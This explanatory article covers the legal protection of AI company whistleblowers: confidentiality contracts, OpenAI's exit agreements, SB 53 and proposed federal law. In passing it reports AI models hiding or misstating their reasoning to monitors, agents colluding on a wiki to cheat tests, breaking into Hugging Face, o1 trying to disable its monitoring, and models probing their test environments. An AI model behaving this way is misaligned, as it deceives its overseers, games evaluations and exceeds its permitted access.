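# AI company whistleblowers: how the law protects them and how their claims of concealed risk are tested

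## Insiders, disclosures and concealed risks

An AI company whistleblower is a current or former employee of an AI developer who reports that the company has broken the law or created a danger, often one unknown to the public and the authorities. The whistleblower may go to a manager, the board, a regulator, a legislator or a newspaper. The best-known cases since 2024 involve OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable models. American law protects only some of these people from dismissal and other reprisals. Their reports are often hard to verify because the company holds most of the evidence.

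### What employees see first

Employees of AI developers test models for dangerous abilities, log incidents in which a model misbehaves, rate how risky each model is, and see the results. Outsiders mostly learn what developers choose to release, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested. The report compares this to the energy industry, where companies understood their products' effects on the climate and did not fully share that knowledge with policymakers. It also cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major AI developers on openness. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about the measures taken against them. Those scores predate SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026 that requires the largest developers to publish more.

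The gap between what insiders know and what outsiders can check is probably widest for models that a company has built but not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who said that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. They said the models are difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Outsiders cannot repeat those tests without the company's permission. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

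Incidents can stay inside a company for weeks or months. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, took over a largely dormant German wiki and used it as a message board for tips on cheating in tests that OpenAI was giving them. Unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The public learned of the episode only in September, partly through two outside researchers who had found 15,000 edits by searching the open web, according to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI then acknowledged the incident and agreed that such events call for more transparency, according to *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for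 more transparency* (Reuters, 2026).

Bommasani and colleagues argued that developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their models, and that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice the harm a technology does once people are using it. Employees learn before outsiders what their company tested, saw and decided, but they may be guessing like everyone else about how a model will affect the wider world.

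### The basic terms

A *disclosure* is information that an insider passes to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. For example, an engineer makes a disclosure by emailing the head of safety or a state attorney general about a failed test.

*Concealment* means withholding or misstating a risk the company knew of, when the company had a duty to report that risk or had said something that the omission made misleading. For example, a developer conceals a risk if it watches its model help a tester plan a serious attack and then announces that testing found nothing of concern. If it had no duty to report the result and said nothing, it would be keeping a secret, which may be irresponsible but isn't concealment in this sense.

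The remaining terms come from the documents that developers publish about themselves. A *safety framework* lists the severe risks that a developer tracks, the levels that trigger safeguards, and the safeguards themselves. Each kind of danger it tracks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, is a *risk category*. Within a category, a *threshold* is the level of capability or risk at which the framework requires a stated action. For example, the threshold for cyberattacks could be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, and the required action could be to withhold the model until the developer has tightened its access controls.

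A *system card* is the report that a developer publishes with a model, giving its test results, risk classification and safeguards. OpenAI's card for o1, a 2024 model, included the unflattering result that o1 tried to deactivate monitoring of its actions 5% of the time in tests that led it to believe it was being monitored and to expect a shutdown if it pursued its goal. An insider who revealed that result today would be repeating what the company had already published. A model that a company keeps for its own use may have no system card, which would leave outsiders with no published account to check an insider's claim against.

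### Four kinds of insider claim

Employees of AI companies make different kinds of alarming claims, which require different evidence to prove, but news reports tend to call all of them whistleblowing.

Some insiders say that their company broke a law. California's SB 53, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* summarizes it, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. Such developers have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. An employee who reports that one of them never published its framework is alleging a violation. An insider who alleges lawbreaking is also alleging concealment if the accusation is that the company knowingly failed to report a risk as the law required. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of general-purpose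 models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the gravest within two. A provider that knew of such an incident and deliberately let the deadline pass would have concealed it.

Other insiders say that the company's work is dangerous even though it breaks no law. A critique of SB 53 in Tech Policy Press cites a parallel in the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful federal activity but caused deaths and lasting damage to people's health. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that an AI developer that releases a model without following its own safety policy could pose a clear risk without violating any statute. California now requires large frontier developers to implement their safety frameworks as well as publish them, so the same conduct could be illegal there today. A claim of danger does not by itself allege concealment,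 since a company can describe a risk fully in public and go ahead anyway.

An insider may instead claim that the company's public statement is false. For example, a system card might place a model below the cyberattack threshold when an engineer has seen internal results that put it above. This type of claim alleges concealment most directly, and it also covers half-truths, which are literally accurate but mislead by leaving something out. It still needs proof that the company knew. The card could be wrong without anyone having hidden anything, because the results never reached the people who wrote it or because two teams read an ambiguous test differently.

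OpenAI's silence about the German wiki is harder to classify. Nolan noted that no American law required the company to disclose the incident, so under the definition above, its silence would count as concealment in the United States only if the silence made an earlier statement misleading. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI about similar cases after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Ryan said that the company refused to answer, which may look bad but is not a false answer. In Europe, a reporting duty may have applied. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki but would not say when, and the date could decide whether OpenAI met any such duty.

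Finally, some insiders say that their company, or the whole industry, is moving too fast. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, gave up his equity, and wrote in September 2026 that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that several current Anthropic employees, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed. Anthropic's alignment lead also wrote that month that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. It is hard to accuse a company of hiding a belief that its own staff post under their names. The claim may be important and right, but it rests on a forecast that no internal document could settle. The senior Democrat on one congressional committee told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme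 predictions usually damage their credibility.

Coxon was still labelled a whistleblower, although his September warning was not based on a hidden test or an unreported incident. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), the speaker of the New York City Council had urged AI whistleblowers to testify, and Coxon was to appear at her request.

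A single news story can also mix these claims. The employees who spoke to Mills said that unreleased models were hard to control and that executives might choose profits over safety. Some also said that companies should stop training new models. The first is a claim of danger, the second a prediction about people and the third a view about pace. The claim about control would become an allegation of concealment if, for example, a company had assured the public that it could reliably contain those models when its staff could not.

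### From the Right to Warn letter to the disputes of 2026

The legal problem came to wide attention on June 4, 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). TIME reported that eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signers wrote that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. They said the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with the public. Without effective government oversight, they argued, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

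Broad confidentiality agreements kept the signers from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. Some also faced pressure to promise not to criticize their companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signers, had put nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it focuses on illegal activity. Many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated, so an employee could believe that a model endangered thousands of people and have no violation to report.

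The letter asked companies, rather than legislatures, to make four commitments. Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk. They would set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a qualified independent organization. They would support open criticism, with protection for trade secrets. They would also not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The signers conceded that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but they wanted to keep the freedom to go public until then. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

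In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if it breaks no law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). By then California had enacted SB 53, which protects some reports of catastrophic danger. The law does not require the company itself to report such a danger to the state's emergency office, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, so much still depends on employees coming forward.

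The disputes of 2026 soon tested these arrangements. After the Hugging Face break-in and the wiki episode, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that the known cases were among a far larger number under investigation. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The researchers say they put safety ahead of the company's interests, while OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

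### Whether the speaker is protected, and whether the claim is true

Every case in which an insider alleges a concealed risk raises the questions of whether the law protects the insider and whether the claim is true. People on both sides tend to confuse the two, treating the insider's firing as a sign that the company had something to hide, or a lack of legal protection as a sign that the claim was worthless.

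To be protected under existing statutes, according to Bommasani and colleagues, a whistleblower must raise a topic that the law covers and follow an established reporting procedure. Neither condition requires the report to be correct. The California provision, as published by FindLaw, requires the employee to have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information reveals either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. For example, a safety engineer employed to assess such risks might see a model apparently seize control of a simulated power grid and tell the state attorney general. If a colleague later found that faulty test software had given the model the passwords, the engineer's claim would be wrong, but the law could still protect the engineer for making it.

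The engineer could also have run a sound test but taken the results to a private research group. Commenting on the OpenAI dismissals, Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, said California law protects disclosures to the government, to law enforcement or within the company, but not to the press or private third parties. Bullock knew of no law that would cover a disclosure to an outside AI safety organization, and thought there probably should not be one. Bullock withheld judgment on whether the dismissals were right, because nobody outside yet knew what the researchers had shared or with whom. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) also reports the reaction of Representative Casar, who said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. On Bullock's reading of the law, the engineer could be right about the danger and still have no claim against the company for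 firing them.

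## Confidentiality contracts and the rules that limit them

AI companies commonly require employees to sign contracts that restrict what they may reveal, and some have asked departing employees for further promises. Several American rules override parts of these contracts, mainly when an employee reports to the government. But Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, that sweeping confidentiality agreements deter reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they can't be enforced.

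### How four contract terms discourage disclosure

A *confidentiality clause*, often called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, forbids an employee to reveal the company's non-public information. The employee may still discuss anything already public and may give opinions, for example that the company is moving too fast, but cannot reveal the internal evidence behind them, which makes a warning easy to dismiss. When the Right to Warn letter appeared in June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that the signers gave so few specifics because their employment agreements forbade them to say more.

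A *non-disparagement clause* forbids criticism, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secret. A former employee who has signed one could breach it by calling a published system card misleading, although any outsider could say the same.

An *equity clawback* lets a company take back shares that an employee has already earned, or "vested". It can make a statement extremely expensive for the employee without forbidding it. A private company can apply similar pressure by shutting someone out of *tender offers*, the occasional share sales it arranges. Employees of a private company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange and often have to wait for these sales, so anyone excluded may be unable to turn their shares into money.

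*Compulsory arbitration* sends disputes between employee and company to a private arbitrator instead of a court. It doesn't restrict what employees can say, but those who expect to lose their jobs for speaking must also expect a closed hearing, with no jury and little chance that the company's documents will become public.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose their vested equity unless they signed an agreement never to criticize the company. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the company had asked departing employees for such lifelong promises since at least 2017, and those who signed became personally liable, without limit, for any financial or reputational harm they later caused it.

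The separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to study them, and a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". In exchange for the promise of silence, the company offered only equity the employee had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

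Most departing employees gave in and signed. One who refused and sought legal advice then received new documents with a different threat, that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. OpenAI could have carried out that threat and still truthfully said that it had never clawed back anyone's equity.

Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, which put at risk equity worth nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal left him free to criticize OpenAI, but he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted as an employee.

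The company backed down within a week of the first Vox report. On May 18 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then obtained documents that made these accounts harder to believe. Kwon had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day condition. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers for the company that held employees' equity, and those papers allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and to choose who could join a tender offer. The signatures do not prove that either man knew, since executives do sign papers they have not read closely. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked about the contradiction.

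Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on May 23 OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not canceled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. That promise covered Kokotajlo. The company also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing ones, unless both sides had promised not to criticize each other. It was less definite about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that "we don't expect that to change".

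### The complaint to the SEC

The concessions of May 2024 mostly concerned public criticism. In June, anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces investor protection laws. The complaint raised the separate question of whether OpenAI's contracts had stopped employees from reporting to the government. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, then wrote to the SEC's chair on July 1, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter became public in mid-July, after Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave a copy to the press.

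Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* summarizes the four alleged defects in OpenAI's agreements with employees. The non-disparagement terms allegedly made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. The agreements also required employees to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, to keep violations confidential, and to give up government whistleblower awards. On August 1 Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that he was concerned the agreements "may be stifling" protected disclosures to regulators. According to Princeton CITP, OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

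The complaint has no known result. Kohn said in July 2024 that the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues discussed both OpenAI's agreements and the SEC's rule against such contracts but mentioned no action against the company.

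### Rules that override the contracts

That rule is Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. According to eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, it forbids obstructing anyone who wants to tell SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement against such a report, or threatening to, breaks the rule. The main exception protects certain confidential information connected with a lawyer's representation of a client.

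The SEC can punish a company for imposing a silencing agreement even if the agreement silenced no one. The National Law Review (2023) describes a case in which an employer required employees to state that they had filed no complaint with any federal agency in order to receive separation pay, and the SEC treated that requirement as a violation. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the SEC brought a record number of cases under its rule against such agreements in its 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. They add that companies keep writing unenforceable agreements because these still deter employees from speaking out.

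The rule applies to any "person", including privately held companies. In September 2023, the SEC announced a $225,000 settlement with Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company whose separation agreements had required employees to waive whistleblower awards. The complaint against OpenAI, also privately held, made a similar allegation. Some lawyers doubt that the SEC had the authority to write such a broad rule, though a federal court in New York has rejected one challenge, according to The National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024).

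For AI employees, the subject of the report is probably a bigger obstacle than whether the company is public or private. A dangerous model is not in itself a securities violation, but the rule helps if the company may have misled investors about the danger. Even a private company can mislead investors when it raises money.

A second federal law deals with trade secrets, which can include a developer's training methods and unpublished test results. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), a person is immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in court documents filed under seal, which the public cannot read. An employee who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may give the secret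 to their lawyer and use it in the case, as long as any document containing it is filed under seal.

Contractors and consultants have the same immunity as employees. Employers must mention this immunity in any contract that governs confidential information, or refer to a policy document that explains how to report violations. An employer that omits this notice can still sue, but it cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from an employee who never received it.

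The immunity has two important gaps. It requires a suspected violation, so it may not help an employee who reports a grave danger that breaks no law. It also refers only to trade-secret law and does not expressly stop a company from suing for breach of contract.

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a fellow covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. A separate clause, in the text published by FindLaw, forbids contracts that block reports protected by California's general whistleblower statute. As OnLabor points out, companies therefore cannot escape the law by having employees sign broad non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreements.

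The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would go further on arbitration. No contract or company policy could waive the rights it creates, and no agreement could force a worker into arbitration or mediation before they sought relief from the Labor Department or a court. A worker who had already signed an arbitration clause could still get a public trial.

Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but think this protection comes too late for many people. It would help a whistleblower whose company is already trying to enforce an agreement, but a researcher deciding whether to speak would still face the same frightening contract. They want Congress to copy the SEC's approach and make imposing such a contract a violation in itself. They also want the bill to name equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation. The bill already forbids discrimination in the terms of employment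 "or post-employment". A court might read that phrase to include clawbacks, but it might also decide that shares in a private company are too speculative to value.

### One test report and four recipients

Suppose a safety engineer at a private California developer has an internal report showing that the company's new model broke into a well-defended test network without human help. The company has told investors that its tests found no such ability. The engineer received the report in the normal course of work, is a covered employee under SB 53, and has signed a broad confidentiality agreement.

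The engineer is best protected if the report goes to the SEC. The company may have misled investors, so it would break Rule 21F-17 by threatening to enforce the agreement. The trade-secret immunity would apply as long as the engineer sent the report in confidence and only to report the suspected violation. Because the SEC is a federal authority, SB 53 would also apply if the engineer had reasonable cause to think that the model posed a catastrophic risk. If the company had told investors nothing about the model's abilities, Rule 21F-17 might not apply, and the immunity would apply only if the engineer suspected some other violation. SB 53 would still prevent the company from using the contract to block the report.

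The trade-secret immunity also expressly allows the engineer to show the report to a lawyer, in confidence, to find out whether the company broke the law and how to report it. It would not cover an engineer who handed over the report to gain leverage in a pay negotiation. Neither SB 53 nor Rule 21F-17 lists private lawyers among its recipients, so an engineer worried about a contract claim might first describe the problem in general terms and ask the lawyer what they can safely hand over.

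None of these rules lists outside evaluators, such as nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, as permitted recipients. The engineer could argue that the evaluator was only passing the report to an official, since the immunity covers disclosures made "directly or indirectly". That argument would fail if the evaluator kept the report for its own research or published it. The federal bill would not change much, because it covers disclosures to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company. The engineer could share the report safely if the company had authorized the evaluator to receive it, but a company that wants to hide a result is unlikely to give that permission.

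Going to a newspaper is the riskiest choice. The trade-secret immunity covers only disclosures made in confidence, and SB 53's contract ban does not cover disclosures to the press. The company could sue for breach of contract and perhaps for misuse of a trade secret. The engineer could still tell a reporter that the company seems careless, as long as the engineer reveals nothing confidential and has not signed a non-disparagement clause, but readers would have no evidence with which to check the claim.

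### The companies' case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. A rival that obtained a developer's training methods could copy years of expensive work. Foreign governments might want them too, and stealing trade secrets for a foreign government is a federal crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Some test reports would also be dangerous to publish. The engineer's report might describe exactly how the model got into the network, and criminals could use the same method before anyone fixed the weakness.

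The rules address most of these concerns by limiting who receives the information. An official or a lawyer can examine a dangerous test result without publishing it, and a court can read it under seal. The trade-secret immunity also does not protect an employee who breaks into files they had no right to open. A company could still reasonably worry about where its secrets end up, because the immunity covers disclosures to any local government official, and the statute does not require that official's office to be able to protect the file from hackers.

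These arguments are much weaker support for a non-disparagement clause. A confidentiality agreement already covers the training methods and the details of the attack, so a promise never to criticize the company mainly protects its reputation.

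## United States law outside SB 53, and the federal bills

Even when a company cannot enforce a confidentiality agreement, it may still fire an employee who reports a danger. Anti-retaliation laws protect employees from dismissal. The United States has dozens of these laws, each covering certain employers or certain kinds of wrongdoing. As of early December 2026, no federal one dealt specifically with AI. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the laws for private-sector workers mostly protect reports of particular offenses. The two best-known are the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, and the Dodd-Frank Act, which it passed after the 2008 financial crisis.

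### Five existing laws

Five laws matter most to someone who wants to warn the government about an AI model.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Most federal employees, former employees and job applicants | Lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Almost anyone, unless a statute or a secrecy order forbids it |
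| Federal contractor law (41 U.S.C. 4712) | Employees of companies with federal contracts or grants | Serious waste, abuse or lawbreaking connected with the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Congress, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement, courts, or company staff responsible for investigating |
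| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of companies that file reports with the SEC, of their subsidiaries, and of some contractors | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, or fraud against shareholders | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor, or company staff who can investigate |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Employees of public or private companies who report to the SEC | Possible violations of securities law | The SEC, in writing |
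| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors in New York | Any violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body at any level of government |

All five require only a reasonable belief. In federal employment cases, judges ask whether a disinterested observer who knew what the employee knew could have reached the same conclusion.

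The Whistleblower Protection Act allows the widest choice of where to report. In Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter that his agency planned to take marshals off certain overnight flights. The agency's regulations forbade the disclosure, but no statute did. A government scientist who tests AI models could rely on the Act, but an engineer at the company that built the models could not.

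The contractor law applies the same danger standard to some private employees, and a similar statute covers defense contractors. Several AI developers sell models to federal agencies, so some of their staff may have more protection than they realize. The text doesn't expressly require the danger to arise from work on the contract, but a company would probably argue that it must, and a court could agree.

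Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report to any federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, but only if the report concerns fraud or a breach of SEC rules, and it mainly applies to companies with publicly traded securities. It covers an American employee of Google, whose parent company is listed, but usually not an employee of a privately held developer. In Lawson v. FMR (2014), the Supreme Court extended the law to employees of a private firm that managed mutual funds, because the funds were public companies and the firm was their contractor. An employee of a private AI developer that serves a listed company could try the same argument, although some lower courts have read the decision narrowly.

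Dodd-Frank protects employees of private companies too, but only if they have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the real estate company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected securities violations, and the company fired him before he had told the SEC. In Digital Realty Trust v. Somers (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because it defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC. The ruling leaves employees at risk when they do what most companies ask and raise a problem with a manager first. Sarbanes-Oxley protects internal reports, but it gives the employee only 180 days to file a complaint with the Labor Department, and Somers had not filed one.

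New York's law comes closest to what AI employees have asked for. Until 2022, it protected a worker only if the employer had actually broken a law and the violation endangered the public. An amendment that year extended protection to workers who reasonably believe there is either a violation or a substantial and specific danger to the public. Employees must still make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as when the danger is serious and imminent or the employee reasonably expects a supervisor to destroy evidence.

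### A warning before any incident

Suppose a tester at a private AI developer sees a model repeatedly probe its test environment for weaknesses and comes to believe that the model could break out and attack outside systems. No attack has happened, but the tester writes to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks in the United States, and the company fires the tester. Sayidali and colleagues raise a very similar case, based on the Hugging Face break-in, and think it is unclear whether current law would protect the employee.

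Most of the five laws would not protect the tester. The tester is not a federal employee, so the Whistleblower Protection Act does not apply. Sarbanes-Oxley does not apply either, because the company is private and a dangerous test is not fraud. Dodd-Frank offers no protection because the warning did not go to the SEC. The contractor law might apply if the company has a federal contract, but it does not cover warnings to the cybersecurity agency unless that agency oversees the contract. The tester would have been safer writing to a member of Congress.

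New York's law offers the best chance of protection, but only to a tester who works in New York. The agency is a public body, and the tester doesn't have to point to a violation. The company could still argue that an attack on outside computers threatens property and data but not "public health or safety". That argument would be weak if the likely targets included hospitals or power stations, and stronger if the model seemed likely to target only a website for sharing software.

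The result changes if the company has told investors that its models cannot leave their test environments. The tester could then write to the SEC that the statement appears to be false, and Dodd-Frank would apply. A tester's protection may therefore depend on what the company told investors, even though the model would be just as dangerous in either case.

### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would change

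Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, on May 15, 2025, with five cosponsors from both parties, according to the U.S. Senate. It was referred to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the House version, H.R. 3460.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It applies to almost any business that pays them for work, and its definition of AI includes any system that can learn from data and improve. The definition mainly excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. A hospital that builds its own diagnostic model would therefore have the same obligations as OpenAI.

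Two kinds of information qualify for protection. One is an "AI security vulnerability", which the U.S. Senate text defines as a lapse in security that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or other means. An example would be an unguarded server that holds a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy. The definition would not clearly cover a model that escapes on its own, unless the escape let someone acquire it.

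The other kind is an "AI violation", which includes any violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It also includes any failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This part would help the tester most, because it requires no lawbreaking. Neither the Whistleblower Protection Act nor New York's law lists national security among the dangers.

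The wording about failing to respond could be a problem for a tester who writes to the government as soon as the company learns of a danger. The company would have had little time to respond, so the tester might be reporting a danger but not yet a violation. It would be safer to tell a manager first, which the bill also protects, and then go to the government if the company carried on regardless. The tester would need only a reasonable belief that the company's response was inadequate.

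The bill protects reports to the Attorney General, an appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, it protects reports to a supervisor or to anyone the employee reasonably believes has authority to investigate or act. It also protects people who testify or help in an official investigation. A company could argue that a report sent only to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose staff evaluate AI models, is not protected, because the institute has traditionally described itself as a non-regulatory agency.

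Under the bill, an employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, following rules that Congress wrote for airline workers. Those rules give the employee 90 days to file. If the department has reached no final decision after 180 days, and the employee has not delayed it in bad faith, the employee may sue in federal court and have a jury. The bill's own time limits for the lawsuit are much longer, generally three years after the employee learns the relevant facts and six years after the retaliation. An employee who relied on them could miss the 90-day deadline for the complaint that must come first.

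Under the bill, an employee who wins must get their job back with the same seniority, twice the back pay owed, with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. For example, a tester earning $300,000 a year who was out of work for two years would be owed $600,000 in back pay, usually less any earnings from another job, and the bill would double that amount. The bill offers no reward for the information itself, while Dodd-Frank pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what the government collects in cases with penalties above $1 million.

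### How courts read "substantial and specific"

Congress put the phrase into federal employment law in 1978. According to a Senate report from that year, the law would protect a nuclear engineer who reports that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains that the agency is not protecting the environment, because that complaint is too general.

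The leading case is Chambers v. Department of the Interior (2008). The department dismissed Teresa Chambers, the chief of the U.S. Park Police, after she told The Washington Post that her force was short of officers and that accidents had increased on a parkway it patrolled. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that handled these cases, held that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might come and how serious it would be. It gave no protection to warnings of harm that could occur only in speculative or improbable conditions. In 2011 the board that hears federal employment disputes ordered the agency to reinstate Chambers. In the earlier case of Herman v. Department of Justice (1999), a prison psychologist had complained that a prison camp lacked proper arrangements for watching suicidal inmates. The Federal Circuit thought that danger too speculative.

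Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have never required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. They consider the federal standard broader than the test in SB 53, which protects a warning of danger only if the risk is catastrophic. The federal standard is broader for moderate, well-documented dangers. For example, a model that gives hospital patients the wrong doses could meet it without coming near 50 deaths.

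Severe but uncertain dangers fit the standard less well. The court linked likelihood and timing to whether a danger is specific, and severity to whether it is substantial, so a terrible outcome may not make up for a low probability. If a researcher estimates a 1% chance that a model will cause 10,000 deaths, the expected toll is 100, fifty times that of an accident certain to kill two people. A judge could still call the warning speculative and protect a report of the smaller accident. The researcher would also struggle to defend the 1% estimate, because nobody has decades of accident records for such models, and an equally competent colleague might estimate 0.01%.

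The tester is in a better position, because logs of a particular model trying to break out of a particular test environment are much like the engineer's report about a cooling system. A general forecast of catastrophe, such as Jacob Coxon's, would probably fail because it identifies no particular model or failure. Many warnings will fall between these two, such as a report that a model hides its reasoning from the people monitoring it. That behavior makes other dangers harder to detect, but the employee may be unable to say what harm would follow or when.

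The standard also gives employees a reason to wait. More test results would make the danger look more specific and the legal claim stronger, but by then the company may have deployed the model. The bill might ease this problem, because it refers to a danger that AI "may pose". But a judge could equally decide that Congress borrowed familiar wording for the standard and meant it to keep its usual limits. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that a small chance of very great harm can qualify.

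### The defense bill and the Great American AI Act

S. 1792 has made little visible progress on its own. On June 16, 2026, thirteen months after Grassley filed it, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it and its House counterpart only as introduced. Other AI bills have also stalled. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

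This explains the appeal of the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Sayidali and colleagues called the June amendment from Grassley and Coons, SA 6115, the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. They also said it extends protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them, so the change may be smaller than it sounds.

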